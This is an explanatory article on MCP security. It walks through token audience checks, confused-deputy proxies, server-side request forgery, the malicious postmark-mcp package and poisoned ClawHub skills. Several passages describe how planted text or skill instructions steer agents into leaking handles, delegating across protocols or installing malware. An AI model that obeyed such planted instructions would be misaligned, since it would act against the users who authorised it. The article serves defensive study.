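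6. The client attaches the token to each request to the library's server, which checks it every time.

The technique that uses the secret is called Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE). The Model Context Protocol requires clients to stop if the login service doesn't advertise support for PKCE.

The model has no part in these steps. As long as the host keeps the token out of the conversation, planted text can't lead the model to reveal it.

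### Correct and incorrect handling of a token

The library's login service might issue a token with these contents:

```json
{
  "iss": "the library's login service",
  "sub": "user 4821",
  "aud": "the library's MCP server",
  "scope": "hours:read books:reserve",
  "exp": 1796472000
}
```

The token's fields give the issuer, the user, the audience (the service the token is for), the scope and the expiry time. A digital signature lets the library's server confirm that the login service wrote the token and that nobody has changed it. Some login services issue tokens that only they can read, so the server has to query the login service to find out what a token means.

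Before reserving a book, the server should confirm that it trusts the token's issuer, that the token is still valid, that its scope includes `books:reserve` and that its audience is the library's own server. The audience check is easy to overlook because a token that fails it can pass the other three.

Suppose the user has also connected a server that offers a fact of the day, and both servers use the same login service. The fact server's operator receives a token every time the user asks for a fact. If the library's server accepted any token from that login service, the operator could use the fact server's token to look at the user's reservations. The audience check prevents that because the token lists the fact server as its audience.

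The Model Context Protocol requires servers to reject tokens issued for another service. It also requires clients to name the intended server when they request a token, but not every login service supports this. If a token doesn't identify the intended server, the server that receives it has to find another way to confirm that the token was meant for it.

A second mistake is possible when the server needs help from another system. The library might keep its reservations in a system that belongs to another company and has its own login service. A correct reservation tool checks the user's token, then uses a separate one for the other system:

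```python
def reserve_book(request):
    user = check_token(
        request.token,
        issuer=LIBRARY_LOGIN,
        audience=LIBRARY_SERVER,
        scope="books:reserve"
    )
    second_token = get_reservation_system_token(user)
    return reservation_system.reserve(request.book, second_token)
```

An incorrect one forwards whatever it receives:

```python
def reserve_book(request):
    return reservation_system.reserve(request.book, request.token)
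```

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) forbids token passthrough, in which a server forwards a client's access token to another service without checking that the server is the token's intended audience. If a library's server does this with a reservation system that doesn't check audiences either, the setup may work perfectly in testing. But someone with a stolen token can use the library's server as a relay. The reservation system's logs may also attribute requests to the wrong program, which makes an incident harder to investigate. MCP advises separate tokens even for a server that only relays requests, since it may need security controls later.

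### Proxy servers and consent for each client

The confused deputy in MCP's official guidance is a proxy, an MCP server that connects users to another company's service.

A proxy can expose a user's data when another company's service treats the proxy as a single application. Suppose a proxy connects assistants to a document service. The user approves the proxy once, and the document service leaves a cookie in the user's browser so that it won't have to ask again. The service can't distinguish the user's assistant from any other client that uses the proxy. If the proxy lets new clients register themselves and doesn't ask the user about each one, a stranger's client may be able to use the approval the user gave for their own assistant and reach the user's documents.

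The mistake is assuming that consent to the proxy covers every client behind it. Like Hardy's compiler, the proxy has legitimate authority but no record of whose request justifies using that authority.

The remedy is to ask for the user's consent separately for each client. Model Context Protocol requires a proxy to keep a list of the clients each user has approved and check it before sending a user to the other company's login page. The proxy's own consent page must name the client, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the user's approval. That address must exactly match the one the client registered. Plugin makers fixed one of the flaws that Salt Labs found in ChatGPT plugins by requiring the same match.

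The proxy must also wait for the user's answer before it records an approval. Otherwise, an attacker could bypass the consent page.

Users have to read one more screen, and the protection fails if they approve an unfamiliar client without thinking. But this prompt is easier to answer than most consent prompts, because people usually know whether they have just tried to connect a new application.

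### Failures that a better model wouldn't have prevented

In 2025 the MCP server of Asana, a project-management software company, exposed customers' data to other customers. Adversa AI's *MCP Security* attributes the incident to a single line of code and puts the number of affected organisations at 1,000. The exposure did not require anyone to mislead a model. Even after a server has identified the caller, it must make sure that the records it returns belong to that caller, as must any online service with more than one customer.

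*MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) describes a more deliberate attack. The German web host Mittwald ran an MCP server that let customers manage their hosting through an AI assistant. An attacker exploited an error in the server to obtain the session tokens of people who had connected to it, and broke into 56 projects. Mittwald believes the attacker used AI tools, but the only evidence it has offered is the timing of its log entries.

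Audience checks don't stop someone from using a stolen token at the service it was issued for. MCP's rules require secure token storage and recommend short-lived tokens, which give a thief less time to use them.

Attackers have also exploited a faulty check on callers in LiteLLM, which sometimes replaced a caller's verified identity with an empty one and processed the request when it should have refused it. On September 2, 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been used in attacks. It was the first MCP flaw on the list, according to Digital Matters' *The First MCP Flaw in the KEV Catalog Was an Authentication Check* (2026).

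Clients can also trust servers too much. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reported in September that a malicious server could redirect a client's login exchange and take the credentials. Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 of the SDK fix the flaw.

### One flaw in five organisations

In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that five organisations had corrected the same type of error in their MCP servers. They were Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's interministerial digital directorate (DINUM) and the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, the independent researcher who wrote the draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, had reported all five errors.

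The flaw is server-side request forgery, in which a tool accepts an address, or part of one, and the server contacts it without checking where it leads. This is dangerous because a server can often reach places that its caller can't, such as systems behind a company's firewall or the internal address where cloud software gets its credentials. The server is again a confused deputy, because it lets the caller use its position on the network.

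Google's flaw was in its MCP Toolbox for Databases. According to *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the toolbox cleaned up the values callers supplied but then followed redirects without checking their destinations. Google rated the flaw's severity 8.0 out of 10. Its fix checks destinations against lists of allowed and blocked addresses, and guards against a domain name that points to a harmless address during the check and a different one afterwards.

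JPMorgan's server searched documentation and had two tools for fetching pages. One checked each address against an approved list, but the other fetched any address the caller supplied. JPMorgan seems to have introduced this flaw itself, because the Amazon project it adapted never fetched callers' addresses. Weaviate now restricts the relevant settings to Google's addresses. DINUM's server, which gives access to France's open-data platform, had fetched addresses that other people supplied.

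Google's case has a public advisory, but much of the detail about the other cases comes from Mohiuddin. He says that five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' claims, have unresolved findings.

In May, Mohiuddin argued that the problem was structural and predicted that teams that shared no code or owner would all produce it. The October fixes fit that prediction. However, web developers were making this mistake long before MCP existed, and five cases are too few to show how common it is among MCP servers.

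*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft he published under the surname Syed, gives a plausible reason why MCP might encourage it. He writes that servers trust a call's arguments because they expect an authorized host to have vetted them. But the model writes the arguments, and planted text can influence the model. A developer who would never trust an address typed into a public web form might trust one that arrives from a logged-in user's assistant.

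The draft recommends that servers check an address at the moment they connect and again after any redirect. It also recommends that the operating system or container limit where the server can connect, regardless of what the server's own code allows. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) shows why this second layer is useful. It describes a request-forgery flaw, published on December 2 and rated 9.2, in a server that fetches web pages, which is a popular kind of tool. The flaw was in the functions that were supposed to validate addresses. Nobody is known to have exploited it, and version 1.2.0 fixes it. MCP's guidance advises developers not to write these checks by hand, because attackers can disguise addresses in ways that homemade code often misses.

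The same guidance warns that clients are also at risk during login, when they fetch several URLs that the MCP server supplies. A hostile server could supply URLs that point inside the client's own network.

### Whether "protocol pivoting" is new

Mohiuddin's preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (2026) makes a broader claim, describing what he calls "a new attack class". These attacks start in one agent protocol and use the trust between protocols to reach abilities available only through another. Besides MCP, the preprint considers Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents delegate tasks to one another. For example, an agent misled through an MCP tool might delegate a task to a second agent, which accepts it because it trusts the first.

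The draft, which followed about a week later, makes more modest claims. It calls pivoting a "lateral-movement pattern", using the usual security term for moving from one compromised system to others, and acknowledges related work on pivoting within a shared MCP context. Syed submitted the draft as an individual, so it never had the task force's endorsement, and it expired on December 3, 2026.

These are arguably familiar flaws in combination. Google filed its flaw under the general category for request forgery. *Otto Support*, from the security testing company Bishop Fox, calls request forgery and token passthrough "old web vulnerabilities in new packaging", though that description does not cover pivoting.

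The October cases are evidence that unrelated teams repeat an old mistake. They don't settle the question, because a request forgery in one MCP server doesn't require a second agent protocol. Pivoting looks like indirect prompt injection followed by a confused deputy attack, with the deputy in a different protocol. Multi-CaMeL deals with a similar handover between agents.

If one team secures an MCP server and another secures the A2A agent used with it, each may assume that the other has checked the request, so someone has to test the two together.

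### What the July revision changed

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol tightened the login process. A client may deal with many login services, and a hostile one could get the client to send it a code or token that an honest service issued. OAuth specialists call this a mix-up attack. Login services should now identify themselves when they return a code, and clients must check that identity before they exchange the code. Clients also must not reuse credentials from one login service at another.

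The revision also changed how a login service gets information about an unfamiliar client. Previously, the client could register itself on the spot and receive an identifier, a method called dynamic client registration. Now the preferred method is for the client's developer to publish a client metadata document on the web, and the document's address serves as the client's identifier. The login service fetches the document and can decide which domains to trust. Self-registration still works, but a future version of MCP will remove it.

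A metadata document is better evidence of a client's identity than a name the client made up, because only someone who controls the domain can publish there. It works less well for programs on the user's own machine, because their logins return to an address on that machine and a different local program could pose as the real client. Model Context Protocol requires the login service to display the return address's host name and recommends an additional warning when the only return addresses are on the user's machine. The login service also has to guard against request forgery when it fetches the document, since an unknown client supplies the address and could use it for an attack.

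### State handles that pass through the model

The July revision replaced sessions with identifiers called state handles. If the user is building a list of books to reserve, the handle identifies the list.

Model Context Protocol favors handles over hidden session data because the model can see handles and pass them from one tool to another. This means a handle has to enter the model's context, whereas an access token can stay with the client. Text planted by an attacker could lead the model to reveal the handle or use a different one.

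Under the official guidance, servers should not treat possession of a handle as proof of identity. Handles should be random and expire, and the server should store each one with a link to its user. If the library's server takes the user's identity from the token and stores the list under that user, 4821, it can refuse the handle when another reader presents it.

Kale calls a handle that an attacker plants or reads through prompt injection "a valid credential". That is true of a server that accepts a handle from anyone, but too strong for one that follows the guidance, because the attacker would also need the user's token.

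Linking handles to users leaves two gaps. A server that doesn't use authorization has no verified user to link the handle to, so anyone who learns the handle can use it. And if planted text makes the model choose the wrong one of the user's own lists, the server's check still passes because the token and the handle belong to the same person.

### How much work has moved to developers

Kale, who builds agent systems for businesses, argues that the revision moves enforcement from the protocol to developers and the machines where agents run. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri make much the same argument in *The New MCP Specification*, written for Akamai. They acknowledge that stricter OAuth rules greatly reduce login risks, but list several things each developer now has to get right.

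| What the revision allows | What can go wrong | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Clients return saved state to the server | A caller alters it or presents someone else's | Verify that it is intact and belongs to the caller |
| Clients attach metadata to requests | A server believes a caller's claim to be an administrator | Take permissions only from verified credentials |
| Headers repeat the tool's name | A gateway approves one tool and the server runs another | Reject requests in which the header and body differ |
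| Headers can carry tool arguments | Passwords or personal data end up in logs | Keep sensitive arguments out of headers |
| Tasks continue after the caller disconnects | A caller starts more work than the server can handle | Limit the resources each caller can use |

The specification includes a warning to developers to verify returned state, but no method for doing so. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) summarised Zavodchik and colleagues' analysis on June 25. They wrote the analysis before the revision took effect, so they were predicting risks from the design, not reporting attacks on it.

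The criticism is right about the amount of work, but it somewhat exaggerates how much the old protocol did for developers. Session identifiers were worth stealing, and the guidance for earlier versions already had a section on protecting them. The protocol also now enforces stricter login rules.

Developers no longer have a common way to handle sessions. Many will now write their own code for handles, and some will forget to check who is presenting one. The official SDKs could reduce this risk by supplying tested code for this. The flaw in the Python SDK shows that one error in shared code can affect every application that uses it, but developers could correct such an error by installing an update.

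### What a valid token can't prove

Perfect token handling would not have stopped the leak in the GitHub case. Suppose text on a web page leads the library assistant to reserve a book the user has never heard of. The client attaches the user's token, and the library's server runs its checks.

| Check | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Issuer and signature | A login service the library trusts wrote the token |
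| Audience | The token is for the library's server |
| Scope | The user allowed the assistant to reserve books |
| Owner of the handle | The reservation list belongs to the same user |

The request correctly passes every check. The user authorized the assistant to reserve books before this call was made, perhaps months ago. But that approval covered reservations in general, and the token doesn't record what the user asked for today.

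A narrower token scope would limit the damage, but a token that lets the assistant reserve any book the user wants also lets it reserve any book a stranger wants. The server could ask the user to confirm each reservation, but it would have to send that request through the host.

As in the GitHub case, only the host has both the user's message and the proposed call. A token does not show the server whether the host compared them.

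### The four questions

The remote server's operator writes the tool definitions, but accurate definitions wouldn't have prevented any of the failures in this section. Asana's customers could have read every tool description without learning that other customers might see their data.

The model usually chooses the call, but a valid token doesn't prove that it did, because the request could also come from someone who stole the token.

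A tool call runs with the authority in the user's token, and sometimes with more. A call through a proxy may also use the trust that another company places in the proxy. If a server has a request-forgery flaw, a call can also use the server's access to the internal network, which the user never had and couldn't have granted.

The server is supposed to detect a bad token, a handle that belongs to someone else or an address it shouldn't contact. These checks can limit what a misled model does, but they can't show that it was misled. If the assistant reserves the wrong book with a valid token, the host has to catch the mistake before the call goes out. Otherwise, the user will find out when the library says the book is ready.

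## Open registries and the malicious Postmark package

A correct login and a valid access token can't protect users from the developer of a server they chose to install. In September 2025 the developer of postmark-mcp, an MCP server for email, added a line of code that sent the developer a copy of every email the server handled. The security company Koi, which discovered the change, described postmark-mcp as the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

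Businesses use Postmark to send email such as receipts and password resets. Its owner, ActiveCampaign, had put the code for Postmark's MCP server on GitHub. A developer with the username phanpak copied that code and published it under the same name on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| September 15 | phanpak uploads postmark-mcp to npm |
| September 17 | Version 1.0.16 adds a hidden recipient to each email |
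| September 25 | Koi publishes its findings |
| September 26 | OSV, a public database of software flaws, lists the package as malicious from version 1.0.16 |

The first two dates come from The Hacker News (2025), and the last from OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025). The 15 versions before 1.0.16 worked as promised. The package's author seemed to be a real software engineer in Paris with a history of ordinary projects, including 31 other npm packages. When Koi asked for an explanation, the author deleted the package from npm and didn't reply.

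Postmark stated that it had no part in the package and had never published its MCP server on npm. The name was therefore available, and a developer who searched npm for Postmark's server would have found only the copy. Postmark's email service was unaffected.

### Why a better model wouldn't have helped

Suppose the library assistant had sent Maria's email through this server. The model would have proposed a message to Maria with the correct opening hours. The host would have shown the user the correct address, and the user would have approved the message. After that approval, the server would have added the hidden recipient and passed the message to Postmark. The model would have received an ordinary confirmation and correctly reported to the user that Maria had her email.

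Koi's report is inconsistent about the AI assistant's role. One passage describes an assistant that copies email to a stranger because a tool's instructions say to. Another correctly explains that the assistant can't detect the hidden recipient. The server sent the model no information about the copy, so the model had no planted text to resist.

Most of the defences against poisoned descriptions would also have failed. The new version changed the code but not the tool definitions, so a host that pinned or scanned definitions would have found nothing. A rule that limited recipients to addresses the user had typed would have allowed the call, because the model's call contained only Maria's address. Even CaMeL's fixed plan would have produced the same correct call.

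Blocking the server's access to unfamiliar internet addresses probably wouldn't have stopped the copies either, because they left through Postmark, which the server had to contact to do its job. The customer's Postmark email logs should therefore have recorded the extra recipient, and Koi and Postmark both advised users to check them.

### How many people it affected

Koi estimated that the package sent its author between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% were in active use, and treated each of those as a separate organisation that sent 10 to 50 emails a day:

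1,500 × 0.20 = 300 organisations

300 × 10 = 3,000 emails, and 300 × 50 = 15,000 emails

Koi called this estimate a guess, and each step is uncertain. One developer can download a package many times, and automated systems download packages that nobody then uses. The Hacker News counted 1,643 total downloads. If that is right, Koi's weekly figure covers nearly the whole life of the package and shouldn't be multiplied by further weeks.

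Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* gives 15,000 users, probably a mistake for 1,500, since it also repeats Koi's figure of 300 organisations, which is 20% of 1,500. Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails* notes that the true scope is unknown and may have been smaller.

Koi also wrote that all the weekly downloads were still compromised. That is too strong, since anyone who never updated from an earlier version was still running harmless code.

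### Whether MCP was to blame

Koi, which sells software that screens packages, used the case to argue that MCP has no built-in security model. Semgrep also sells security software, but its *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) treats the case mainly as a failure of trust in npm packages and points out that the genuine server on GitHub would have been safe.

Semgrep is closer to right about the cause. Attackers were impersonating software on npm long before MCP existed, and the same hidden line of code would have worked in an ordinary email library. But Koi is right that an agent makes the theft harder to notice. A programmer who adds an email library to a product may read the code or test what it sends. Someone who adds a server to an assistant may see only the assistant's report that the email was sent.

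### What a registry listing means

A listing can mean anything from "this account uploaded some code" to "a reviewer tested this server".

| Where the user finds the server | What the operator checks | What the listing is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| npm | The publisher's account, with some scanning for malware | That account uploaded the package |
| The official MCP Registry | Control of a GitHub account or web domain | The publisher has a right to the name |
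| A curated directory | The publisher, the server or both, depending on the operator | Somebody other than the author has assessed it |
| An open marketplace | Often very little | Somebody submitted it |

The official registry opened as a preview on September 8, 2025, a week before phanpak's upload. Model Context Protocol (2025) described the registry's entries as "self-reported information". Each entry gives a server's name, its package location or remote address, and instructions for starting it. The registry doesn't hold the servers' code.

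According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, someone who signs in with the GitHub account `alice` can publish only under names that begin with `io.github.alice/`. A publisher has to prove control of example.com to use a name that begins with `com.example/`. The registry also verifies that the publisher of an entry owns the package the entry points to, for example by looking for the server's registered name inside the package.

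These rules would have prevented phanpak from listing the copy under Postmark's domain, but not under a name such as `io.github.phanpak/postmark-mcp`, because phanpak controlled both the account and the package. A user would have had to notice the first half of the name and know that Postmark doesn't publish from that account. Many people would look only at the second half, particularly if their host displayed a short title.

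The registry leaves code scanning to npm and similar services, and to the marketplaces that copy its entries. Model Context Protocol tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The registry's maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work, but they don't remove servers for being badly written or having security vulnerabilities. That policy is reasonable for a catalogue that other services are supposed to filter, but the word "official" misleads users who take it to mean "safe".

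Control of a name also fails to protect users if an attacker gets into the real owner's account. In November 2025, OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) listed three versions of an MCP server from Postman as malicious. (Postman makes software for testing APIs and is unrelated to Postmark.) The package was in Postman's own section of npm, so a user who checked the publisher's name would still have trusted it.

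### Curated directories and open marketplaces

A curated directory can catch more because someone examines the server itself. OpenAI reviews the plugins in its public directory. Stacklok, which runs a registry for its ToolHive software, combines automatic checks with manual reviews and separates "Verified" servers from experimental or community ones.

Some of Stacklok's criteria measure popularity and community support. These criteria help users avoid abandoned projects, but an attacker can fake popularity and support or earn them honestly before attacking. phanpak's record would have looked good to a reviewer who didn't ask why Postmark's server came from someone else's account.

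OX Security, which also investigated how MCP starts local servers, submitted a test server to 11 marketplaces, and nine accepted it. Tech Newsday's *Researchers warn Anthropic protocol flaw could expose up to 200,000 servers* reports that the server ran only harmless commands. OX Security reports that only GitHub's registry blocked the submission, but does not explain what happened at the remaining marketplace. GitHub's registry is separate from the official MCP Registry, though GitHub supports both.

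The result is good evidence that getting listed was easy, but weaker evidence about how long real malware would stay listed, because a marketplace might remove a harmful server after scans or complaints. Reviewers must also expect local servers to run commands, so accepting a harmless one isn't necessarily careless. OX reported that the nine marketplaces did no review, which is the more serious failing.

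Straiker, a security company, described a campaign in which attackers copied a legitimate server, added malware that stole saved passwords and login keys, and submitted it to MCP Market. The marketplace listed it beside genuine servers.

A safe listing can also become dangerous later. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) covered 67,057 servers from public registries. It found that one marketplace, mcp.so, could leak server owners' tokens, which would let attackers alter benign servers. Many listings point to GitHub repositories that the marketplace doesn't control. If a repository's owner deletes or renames their account, someone else may be able to take over the old address.

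### What the large scans counted

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (2025), by Hasan and colleagues, was an early large study of how common security problems are in MCP servers. According to *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026), Hasan and colleagues examined 1,899 servers for security, maintenance and general health, using static analysis (software that inspects code without running it) and other methods. They reported general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of servers and signs of tool poisoning in 5.5% of those they checked for it.

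*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a scan of 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools. The scanner, SCAN-MCP, first finds the code behind each tool. A language model then suggests how input from a caller might reach a dangerous operation, such as running a command or reading a private file. Ordinary software discards suggestions that don't fit the structure of the code. For each remaining suggestion, SCAN-MCP writes a report that includes a proposed way to demonstrate the problem.

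SCAN-MCP also looks for problems that arise from combining two or more tools, which reviewing each tool alone could miss. For example, one tool may refuse to run forbidden commands, while another on the same server lets the caller save them in a file. If the first tool checks only the command it receives and not the file that command runs, the caller can run the forbidden commands through the file.

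The scan produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 (31%) involved a chain of tools. Zha and colleagues then took 150 reports from a sample of 100 servers and tried to reproduce each one in an isolated environment.

| Type of report | Checked | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool | 130 | 105 | 80.8% |
| Chain of tools | 20 | 19 | 95.0% |
| Total | 150 | 124 | 82.7% |

The researchers also tried the last tool in each of the 19 confirmed chains without the earlier steps. It never produced the harmful effect on its own, which is good evidence that the combination caused it.

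These figures describe how often SCAN-MCP's reports were correct, and one server can account for many reports, so they don't mean that 82.7% of MCP servers are vulnerable. Zha and colleagues warn against using the number of reports to measure how common vulnerabilities are.

Other studies examined servers that were already running. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) combined 11 sources to find more than 21,000 server instances on the public internet, then tested some of them directly. Of the servers tested, 91.8% lacked OAuth. Across the confirmed servers, 687 tools could run system commands without access controls.

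### Why the percentages differ so much

Endor Labs, which sells software security products, reported 82% for 2,614 MCP implementations. That is more than ten times Hasan and colleagues' 7.2%, but the two figures measure different things.

| Study | What it examined | Result | What the result counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | Code of 1,899 servers | 7.2% | Servers in which a scanner found a general vulnerability |
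| Endor Labs | 2,614 implementations | 82% | Those using file operations prone to path traversal |
| Padilla | Running servers on the internet | 91.8% | Servers without OAuth |
| Zha and colleagues | Code of 10,121 servers | 27,123 | Reports, not servers |

Path traversal is a flaw that lets a caller reach files outside the intended folder. A server that opens files can have this flaw unless it checks the path properly. Some accounts of the 82% figure nevertheless describe all those servers as vulnerable.

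A missing OAuth login isn't always a flaw either, because some servers hold nothing private and others use another kind of key. Padilla's 687 unprotected command tools are a better reason for concern than the 91.8% figure.

Scan results also depend on whether the sample includes abandoned experiments or only servers people use. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) collected listings from six marketplaces and found them inflated by low-value entries. Running servers are also hard to count, since 41.6% of those Padilla confirmed were gone three days later.

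Security companies have a commercial reason to publicise the broadest measure, and academics also benefit from striking numbers. Readers can correct for this by checking how many of the reported problems someone reproduced. By that standard, the 124 confirmed reports are more useful than any of the larger figures.

None of these scans shows how many servers are malicious. Zha and colleagues assumed that servers were honest and looked for ways a caller could abuse them. SCAN-MCP would probably have missed the change in postmark-mcp, because the tool is supposed to send email and the hidden address didn't come from the caller.

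### Skills, which install instructions directly

Agent skills, which ChatGPT plugins can also contain, have an even weaker boundary than MCP servers. A skill often includes scripts as well as written instructions. The agent treats the instructions as guidance from its user and runs the scripts with its own permissions. There is no separate server and no tool definition to pin, although a host can still require approval before the agent runs a command.

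ClawHub is a public marketplace of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. In February 2026, Koi audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which seemed to come from a single campaign. At the time, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there.

Many of the malicious skills claimed to need an extra program to work. That program was malware, in some cases software that steals passwords from Macs. The attacks exploited the false assumption that setup instructions in a listed skill were safe to follow. Either an agent or a person could be misled into following them, so a model that better resisted malicious instructions would have solved only part of the problem.

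About 12% of the skills were malicious, which is alarming, but that share reflects how easily one group could publish in bulk more than how many skill authors are dishonest. It also doesn't show how many people installed the malicious skills.

OpenClaw responded by letting users report skills, and ClawHub began to hide any skill with more than three reports from different users. OpenClaw then added scanning through VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. ClawHub blocks skills the scan identifies as malicious, puts warnings on suspicious ones and rescans all active skills daily.

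These were sensible changes, but reports usually come after somebody has installed the skill, and a group with several accounts could file reports to hide an honest competitor's skill. Scanning is better at recognising known malware than at judging prose. A skill can contain no malware itself but tell the reader where to download some. OpenClaw acknowledged that scanning would miss some things, including cleverly hidden instructions to the model.

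### What each defence would have caught

**Version pinning.** Many hosts start a local server by giving a launcher the name of its package. If the configuration doesn't specify a version, the launcher may fetch a newer one. An entry for the library's server could fix the version like this:

```json
{
  "command": "npx",
  "args": ["-y", "city-library-mcp@1.0.15"]
}
```

Pinning postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would have protected its existing users. Pinning wouldn't have helped someone who first installed the package at 1.0.16, or the users of a ClawHub skill that was malicious from the start. Users can pin container software to a hash of its exact contents instead of a version number, but they can't pin the code of a remote server, because its operator can change it at any time.

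Pinning also delays security fixes. A compromise is to wait a week or two before installing ordinary updates. Koi published its findings eight days after the malicious version appeared, so a two-week wait would have been enough here. But waiting works only if somebody else examines the new version in the meantime.

Phanpak wrote version 1.0.16, so a signature from phanpak would have been valid. Signing would have helped only users who required a signature from Postmark, which had published no npm package to sign. In Postman's case, a signature could have exposed the bad versions if the attacker had access to the npm account but not to the signing key.

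A source review that compared version 1.0.16 with Postmark's code on GitHub could have found the extra line. A review of version 1.0.15 would have found nothing wrong, so reviewers have to repeat the comparison for each update. They also have to examine the package users will install, because it may differ from the code on the project's GitHub page. For ClawHub, a reviewer could have questioned the unfamiliar download from the setup instructions alone.

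Deleting postmark-mcp from npm stopped new installations but left existing copies running. The official registry has the same limitation. Its maintainers remove a server by marking it as deleted, and other marketplaces may then drop it from their lists. To protect someone who had already installed the server, a host would have to check for that mark and disable it. OpenAI, by contrast, could withdraw a ChatGPT plugin for everyone because it controlled the host.

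Users could have stopped the copies faster by cancelling the key the server needed to send email through their Postmark account. That would not have recovered the emails already sent, so Koi and Postmark also advised changing any passwords or keys in those emails.

For most people, the easiest of these precautions is to check the publisher's own website before installing a server, which would have led them away from the fake Postmark package. A company with many developers can do more by keeping its own list of approved versions and reviewing the changes in each new version before adding it.

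### The four questions

ActiveCampaign wrote the original server, and phanpak published a duplicate along with its tool definitions. The definitions were accurate except that they didn't mention the hidden copies of emails the server sent. With a skill, the author writes instructions directly for the model, so there may be no tool definition.

The model chose to send the email, as the user wanted, but the server's author added a recipient that never appeared in a tool call. On ClawHub, a harmful skill could influence the agent's choices or persuade users to install the malware themselves.

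The email and the copy both went out under the authority of the user's Postmark account. A key that allowed only sending would not have prevented the theft, because the attacker needed only permission to send. A malicious skill could use whatever permissions the agent had on the user's computer.

Nothing misled the model in the postmark-mcp case, so checking whether it had been misled would have found no problem. To catch the problem, someone had to notice the change in the package or the extra address in Postmark's logs. A user who checked only the assistant's work would have seen that Maria got the right email, and would have had no reason to look further.
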